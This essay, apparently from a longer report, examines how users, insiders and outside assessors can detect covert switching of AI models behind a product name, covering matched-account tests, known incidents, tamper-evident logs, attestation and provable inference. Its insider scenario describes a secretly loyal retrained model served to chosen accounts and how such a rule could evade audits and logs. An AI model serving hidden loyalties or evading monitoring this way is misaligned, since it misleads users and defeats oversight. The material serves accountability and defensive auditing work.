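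The affected person usually has no answer from the unswitched model to compare with. Asking a colleague may not help, since the colleague's account could fall under the same rule. Old versions may be unavailable too. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) points out that OpenAI had not provided a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o, and that the newest snapshot available was from November 2024. A user who thought GPT-4o had changed in the summer of 2025 had no official snapshot from that spring to test.

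A bad answer also has many innocent explanations, and when the user complains, the post joins the complaints that people make constantly, even when nothing is wrong.

The optimistic view that a switch would be noticed is convincing when a company substitutes another model for thousands of people for weeks and the replacement's name appears in a log. It is much weaker when a few dozen accounts get modestly worse answers from the right model. Those users might well feel that something was wrong, but they would probably need help from inside the company, or a carefully matched comparison, to prove it.

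### Comparing matched accounts

One way to test for a narrowly aimed switch is to send the same prompts from accounts that might be affected and from others that shouldn't be. But ordinary accounts already get different answers, which makes a switch harder to detect. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste identical prompts into their own accounts. When the models were asked to recommend companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of answers through the API but only 35% of those from users' accounts. On one multiple-choice medical question, the users' accounts produced all four possible answers.

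Part of that gap may come from the apps' own system prompts, but a user's chat history also matters. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini 514 exam questions after showing it samples of real chat histories. On 23% of the questions, at least one of the resulting answers had never appeared in ten runs without a history. Different answers to an exam question on two accounts therefore don't prove that the accounts were served different models.

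A fair comparison uses volunteers who have the same plan, verification status, region and settings, and who turn off memory and custom instructions. They send the prompts in new conversations at the same times of day. Half the prompts concern the suspected topic, and the rest are ordinary prompts of similar length and difficulty. The graders don't know which account produced each answer.

The table gives invented success rates for four possible situations.

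| Situation | Control accounts, ordinary prompts | Control accounts, suspected topic | Suspected accounts, ordinary prompts | Suspected accounts, suspected topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | 80% | 75% | 80% | 75% |
| Switch tied to the topic | 80% | 45% | 80% | 45% |
| Switch tied to the account | 80% | 75% | 60% | 55% |
| Switch for that topic on those accounts only | 80% | 75% | 80% | 45% |

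The last situation is the narrowest, and a single number picks it out. The tester subtracts each group's score on the suspected topic from its score on ordinary prompts, then compares the two gaps:

$$D = (80 - 45) - (80 - 75) = 30$$

D is zero in the other three rows. A switch tied only to the account instead lowers that account's scores on every topic. A switch tied only to the topic affects every account equally, so comparing matched accounts can't show whether the model was switched or the topic is simply hard. To tell the difference, the tester needs older answers to the same prompts, or a route to the model where the rule doesn't apply.

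The number of accounts matters more than the number of prompts, because a thousand answers from one account may all reflect a single flag or setting. Suppose the tester calculates the gap between ordinary and suspected prompts for each account, and every suspected account has a larger gap than every control. With two accounts in each group, that would happen by chance one time in six. With three it would be one time in 20, and with four, one time in 70, so four accounts per group is a sensible minimum.

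The accounts should also belong to different organisations, because a provider such as OpenAI can restrict a whole organisation at once.

The one-word questions described earlier are an easy check to add for an account-wide switch to another model. In a blinded trial, Parikh queried ten models through a different host and identified all ten using the full set of more than 90 questions, each asked twice. With only the best twenty questions, Parikh identified eight. These questions suit cases like the flagged Codex accounts, but they would miss a switch triggered by topics such as cybersecurity or model training, because questions like "Name a sound" don't involve those topics.

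A positive result shows that the two groups got different treatment, though published rules about verification or past flags may still explain it.

### How the known cases came to light

In the table, "feel" means users sensed worse or different answers, and "metadata" means a log or usage record. Several of the cases were faults or setting changes, and some weren't narrow. They are useful for comparison because we know how they were discovered.

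| Case | Share affected | Size of the change | Route of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Claude Sonnet 4 requests, August 2025 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Feel, then internal inquiry |
| Broken GPT-5 router, August 2025 | Not published | Large enough for widespread complaint | Feel, then disclosure the next day |
| Emotional messages in ChatGPT, September 2025 | Not published | A different model with a stricter manner | Feel, then metadata |
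| Codex answers changing language, autumn 2025 | Under 0.25% of sessions | Obvious in a single answer | Internal inquiry |
| Flagged Codex accounts, February 2026 | Not published | An older model and slower responses | Feel, then metadata |
| Three changes to Claude Code, spring 2026 | Different for each change | 3% on one test, for one of the changes | Feel and users' logs, then internal inquiry |
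| Hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | About 0.03% of traffic | Not published | Disclosure |
| GPT-5.4 mini in Codex usage records, 2026 | Not published | Unknown | Metadata |

The last case comes from *Why Is GPT-5.4 Mini Showing Up in My Codex Usage?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. A participant who had selected only GPT-5.5 wrote, "I also never realized they were mixing and matching". The smaller model was noticed through the usage record, not the answers. A reply suggested that Codex's memory features also mix models, so the smaller model may have been helping with background tasks.

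In five of the eight cases, the search began because users felt that something had changed, but nobody could say what had happened until users had a log or the company investigated or admitted it. The Sonnet 4 fault gives some idea of how large a problem must be to get noticed, since complaints stood out only when the share of misrouted requests rose above its early level of 0.8%. Even that early level was about 27 times the share Anthropic gave for the Fable 5 safeguard, though the Sonnet fault was spread over many more users.

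The Fable 5 case is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic made the safeguard visible within two days, so users had little chance to discover the hidden version from the answers. If it had stayed hidden, an affected laboratory might have discovered it by August.

The table also can't include undiscovered switches, and more research into the known cases won't fix that. If people discover half of all narrow switches, there is on average one undiscovered switch for each known one, and if they discover a tenth, there are nine. The known cases can't be used to tell which figure is closer, or whether any undiscovered switches exist. The table has no case in which users proved, from the answers alone, a subtle change that affected only a small group. That is to be expected whether companies rarely make such changes or make them often without anyone finding out.

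## Checking routing from inside the provider

Someone inside an AI company can look up which model answered a request, if the records are complete and accurate. But an employee who can edit the routing rules could also misuse them to change which model answers requests from a few chosen accounts, without changing the published models or system prompts.

### Why insiders are a concern

*AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, assesses the risk that a small group could use AI to seize power. One danger is secret loyalty, in which an AI system serves one person's interests while appearing to serve everyone. The report recommends auditing models for such loyalties, monitoring AI systems for suspicious behaviour and preventing insiders from tampering with training.

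A routing rule could get past defences that focus on training. Suppose an engineer adds a rule that sends requests from 40 accounts at a newspaper to a retrained copy of the usual model. The copy steers reporters away from stories about the engineer's political allies, but the label still shows the usual model's name. Auditors who test the product from their own accounts get the usual model. The engineer can delete the rule in minutes, whereas a loyalty trained into the main model would remain in every copy of its weights.

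The engineer could also do the reverse and give allies a powerful unreleased model, or one without safety checks. No user would complain about this, because none would get a worse answer.

Both schemes need a second model running on the company's servers, which colleagues could find. Simply weakening the newspaper's answers would be easier, since the company probably already runs an older or smaller model that it could use.

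No employee is known to have secretly rerouted chosen users. As far as anyone has established, the switches documented in 2025 and 2026 were company policies or faults. The closest public case involved a system prompt. In May 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt of its Grok chatbot. xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts, but a routing rule wouldn't appear in a published prompt.

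### Five checks on rules and records

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of every model and rule allowed to answer under a name | Unapproved models and forgotten rules | An approved rule with a false purpose | Whoever compares the list with the live servers |
| Review of each routing change by a second person | One insider acting alone, and many mistakes | Two people working together, or a change made outside the review system | The reviewer and anyone with emergency powers |
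| Tamper-evident logs | Records edited or deleted later | Records that were false from the start | The software that writes them and the holder of the outside copy |
| Comparison of logged routes with the published policy | Rules that break the policy | Anything a vague policy allows | The people who write the policy and run the comparison |
| Staff use of the same build as customers | Faults that affect many users | Rules aimed at accounts that staff don't use | Staff who report problems and managers who act on them |

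The list should come from a scan of the live servers, because engineers working from memory will leave things out. In the newspaper case, the scan would find a set of weights that nobody had approved, unless the engineer had registered it as an experiment. Each entry therefore needs an owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date. The list should also cover feature flags like those OpenAI cleared out of Codex, so it may be long.

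Reviewers also have to see changes to data. "Add 40 accounts to experiment 212" looks harmless if the reviewer can't see that all 40 belong to one newspaper. During an outage, an engineer may need to reroute traffic before anyone can review the change. The company can allow this if the emergency rule expires automatically, perhaps after a day, and someone reviews it afterwards.

A company can also review old code changes. In the Codex investigation, Tibo and colleagues reread more than 100 changes to the system that passes requests to the models, and compared the exact tokens sent by versions of the system from several months. This was enough to find the two stray line breaks. But the engineers were looking for accidents, so their success doesn't show how easily they would have found a rule that a colleague had disguised.

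#### Making a log hard to rewrite

A useful log entry ties each response to the model the user requested, the snapshot that answered, and the rule that selected it. To make later changes visible, the company can link the entries with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and the double bar means the two are joined before the function H turns them into the new fingerprint. Editing an old record changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to an outside organisation every hour, the engineer can't quietly rewrite yesterday's log.

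A related design arranges the fingerprints in a tree, so customers can check that the log contains their responses without seeing anyone else's. For a service with 100 million responses a day, each check needs about 27 fingerprints of 32 bytes, less than a kilobyte in all.

None of this prevents someone from writing a false record in the first place. The engineer's rule could send a request to the biased copy and record the usual model. A separate record from the server that ran the model, with a fingerprint of the weights it loaded, would contradict the router's record. The engineer would then have to corrupt both systems, which would ideally be run by different teams.

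#### Comparing the log with the policy

If the newspaper's 40 accounts each send 20 requests a day, the rule affects 800 of 100 million responses, or 0.0008%. No chart of total traffic would show the rule, and an outside tester would need a great many answers to infer it. But someone with the log can list all the rules by the number of accounts they cover, and a rule for 40 accounts at one organisation would stand out.

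The company can also replay logged requests through the published rules and check whether the rules select the same models the router did. The log has to include the information available to the router at the time, such as account flags and server load. Otherwise, a legitimate fallback during a busy hour will look like a violation. The check is weak if the policy is vague, since almost any route will comply with a policy that says the company "may use other models to improve the service".

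Staff use of the product is the weakest of the five checks against a targeted switch. Employees might have noticed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 sooner if they had all used the public build, but they would never have received the answers sent to the newspaper.

### Proving which model ran

Logs depend on software that the company controls. Three technical methods reduce how much an outsider has to take on trust.

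#### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to alter. In a process called attestation, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software and weights loaded there and signs it with a key the manufacturer installed. The customer's program checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint, which doesn't reveal the weights, with the one the provider published for that model.

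Cai and colleagues consider this a promising way to prove which model is running, with less performance overhead than cryptographic proof. But it requires specific hardware, and the provider has to adopt it. The customer must trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the protection. Someone also has to link the fingerprint to the product name. A signature can show that the same weights answered on Monday and Friday, but a customer who has never seen Opus 5.5's weights must rely on Anthropic or an assessor to say that those weights are Opus 5.5's.

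#### Running a sample again

An assessor with access to the weights can rerun a random sample of logged requests. Since rounding differences can change the text, the assessor checks whether the claimed model would have given each logged token a reasonable probability. Cai and colleagues found that such probabilities, where available, offer stronger guarantees than text alone. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens and Anthropic's API returned none. An assessor inside either company wouldn't need the API to get them.

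If another model wrote 0.1% of responses, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. To have the same chance of including one of the newspaper's 800 responses, the sample would have to be about 374,000. If the check wrongly flagged one in 10,000 responses from the advertised model, the assessor would have to sort about 37 false alarms from an average of three real cases, even if the check detected every real case.

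Sampling some responses for every rule and every large customer would be much more efficient. If the newspaper asked for an investigation, a few dozen of the answers it received might be enough. These should include answers to questions about the political allies, because a lightly retrained copy may behave almost exactly like the original on other subjects.

The company could also cheat by replacing the biased answers in the log with new ones from the right model. The newspaper can expose this if it has kept the answers it received.

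#### Cryptographic proof

A provider can publish a cryptographic commitment to a model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and then prove that those weights generated a particular response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve, which uses a type of short proof called a zkSNARK. The dangers the paper mentions include a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model and an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the user.

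The main obstacle is overhead. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only some of their weights for each token. With that much overhead, no company is likely to generate a proof for every answer in a popular chatbot.

The company could prove which weights generated a sample of its responses. If an outsider picked one response in 1,000 after the company had locked its log, the proofs would add roughly 7% to 9.5% to the cost of running the model. The sample would have a 55% chance of including at least one of the newspaper's 800 daily responses, and a 98% chance within five days. If it did include one, the company couldn't produce a valid proof that the usual weights had generated that response.

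### What a proof leaves out

Proof that model A produced an answer does not show that the router should have chosen A. If an automatic setting sent a hard medical question to a small model, the company could prove that the small model answered it, but the customer would still have received the wrong model. The proof would be equally valid if the router had chosen that model because a safety classifier flagged the question by mistake.

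The proof also doesn't cover other people's answers. An engineer could give allies an unreleased model while still giving every ordinary customer valid proof that they had received the advertised one.

Extending the proof to the router would help with the first problem. The company could commit to the routing rules as well and prove that they selected A for a given request. But the rules use information from elsewhere in the company. If someone had falsely marked the newspaper's accounts as a security risk, the router could follow its rules and still send the newspaper's requests to another model. An investigator would have to find out who had set the flag and why.

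Detecting unequal treatment requires a complete log of everyone's requests, or at least customers who can compare what they received, which is easy to do with fingerprints. If a provider publishes one fingerprint for each model name, it can't give one customer different weights under that name without contradicting its public statement. If two customers using an automatic setting get different fingerprints, the difference would still need an explanation, because the router may have had good reason to choose different models.

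The proof has to cover the prompt as well as the weights. Anthropic's original plan for Claude Fable 5 listed prompt modification among the ways it might weaken answers. The published weights could have produced an answer weakened this way, so a proof that ignored the added prompt would have passed.

Proof is still useful because it ensures that the label is accurate. Once the newspaper's responses carry the fingerprint of the retrained copy, the company can detect the mismatch by comparing its routes with its policy.

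### What outside assessors can see

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Routing fits that argument because someone testing a finished model can't see the rules that decide who gets it.

Anthropic and OpenAI had each let outside assessors in for short visits earlier in 2026. Both announced broader programmes that autumn, but neither announced a review of customer routing.

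| Company and assessor | Announced work | Does it cover customer routing? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Not named, but the access may be broad enough |
| Anthropic, Accenture | Testing models, alignment and safeguards | Not named, though safeguards can involve switching |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models undermine their developers' control | No |
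| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and monitoring | No |
| OpenAI, Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training | No |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Syzov's report for InternetUA (2026), six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

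Anthropic had earlier described a broader purpose for such access in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), where it said that embedded evaluators could follow the decisions governing how models are "built and deployed" and verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. A routing rule is a decision about deployment, so an evaluator could reasonably ask to see it. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should be able to see.

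An outside assessor who gets access to a provider's records may still be unable to publish the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. Under those terms, an assessor might report that routing records matched the policy but leave out the records readers would need to check this.

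OpenAI's programme is narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying its first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". That stated scope does not include what happens when a customer sends a message. Assessors can receive source code and access to monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation's needs.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from safety researchers. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". Its staff have six weeks, OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI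 uses only internally.

The assessors negotiated some useful protections. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months, and according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo about a secret routing rule and OpenAI didn't confirm it, Apollo would need other evidence, such as a log entry, before it could publish the information.

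Even a small team can find problems from inside a provider. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In a later six-day investigation at OpenAI, the assessors couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable. Someone checking routing would face the same difficulty with millions of log entries.

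Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, starting with the monitoring of internal AI agents, those agents' permissions, and model alignment. Checking permissions could reveal that an AI agent can edit the routing rules, but not how the existing rules affect customers, so a company would have to add that to the scope. Continuous access matters especially here because an engineer who knows when the assessors leave could add a rule afterward.

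### Legal duties and contracts

Charnock and colleagues cite two sets of rules that involve outside assessment. Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Developers must also hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with that section of the law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

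Neither of these provisions requires a company to name the model behind each answer. An Illinois audit might examine switching between models for safety if the company relied on it to prevent a catastrophe, but it almost certainly would not examine switching to save money.

Cai and colleagues write that an undisclosed substitution breaks the "implicit contract" with the user. That reasonably describes what customers expect, but it isn't a legal ruling. Whether a false model name breaches a contract or misleads a consumer depends on the country, the advertising and the terms of service. A clause permitting the company to use "other models" could weaken a complaint considerably.

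A business customer with enough bargaining power can ask for a more precise contract. It could define the model by a dated snapshot, list the permitted substitutes, and require the true model name in every response. It could also require the provider to keep routing records for an agreed period, show them to an independent assessor after a dispute, and refund the customer for substituted answers. The refund is the easiest of these terms to enforce if the records exist.

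### Objections from providers

Providers have good reason not to publish their full routing rules. Someone trying to misuse a model could study which requests trigger a safety switch, and a competitor could learn how the company controls its costs. Anthropic gives both misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for showing some information only to assessors. These are much weaker reasons to stop an assessor from reading the rules on the company's premises. The company could also publish the number of rules, the models they can select and how many accounts each rule affects, perhaps in broad ranges.

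Assessors create a security risk because they may see valuable information unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, access limits, activity records, and restrictions on taking copies away, but warn that too much control can stop assessors from following up unexpected findings. For a routing review, read-only access to the rules and logs seems a sensible compromise.

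Privacy is a harder problem, because a log that connects named people with safety flags could expose someone's illness or distress even without the text of their messages. Most checks can use a code in place of the account name, and the company can delete old records on a fixed schedule. But tests that rerun a response require the original prompt. The company could limit those tests to customers who consent, though an insider might then substitute models only for other customers. Running the tests on a protected machine that returns only a pass or a fail would cover more people, and the assessor could ask for the text only after a failure.

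The objection about cost applies mainly to cryptographic proof. Storing a few hundred bytes about each response costs little compared with running a large model, and a provider needs some of the same information for billing. Reviews and assessors' questions take engineers' time, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this can displace other work. Standard agreements and a dedicated contact at the company would reduce the burden.

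Companies may also worry that assessors will find something embarrassing or illegal. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A short delay is reasonable if publishing at once would help an attacker. But a company may fix a secret routing rule by deleting it, so the assessor needs a copy of the log before the company receives the finding.
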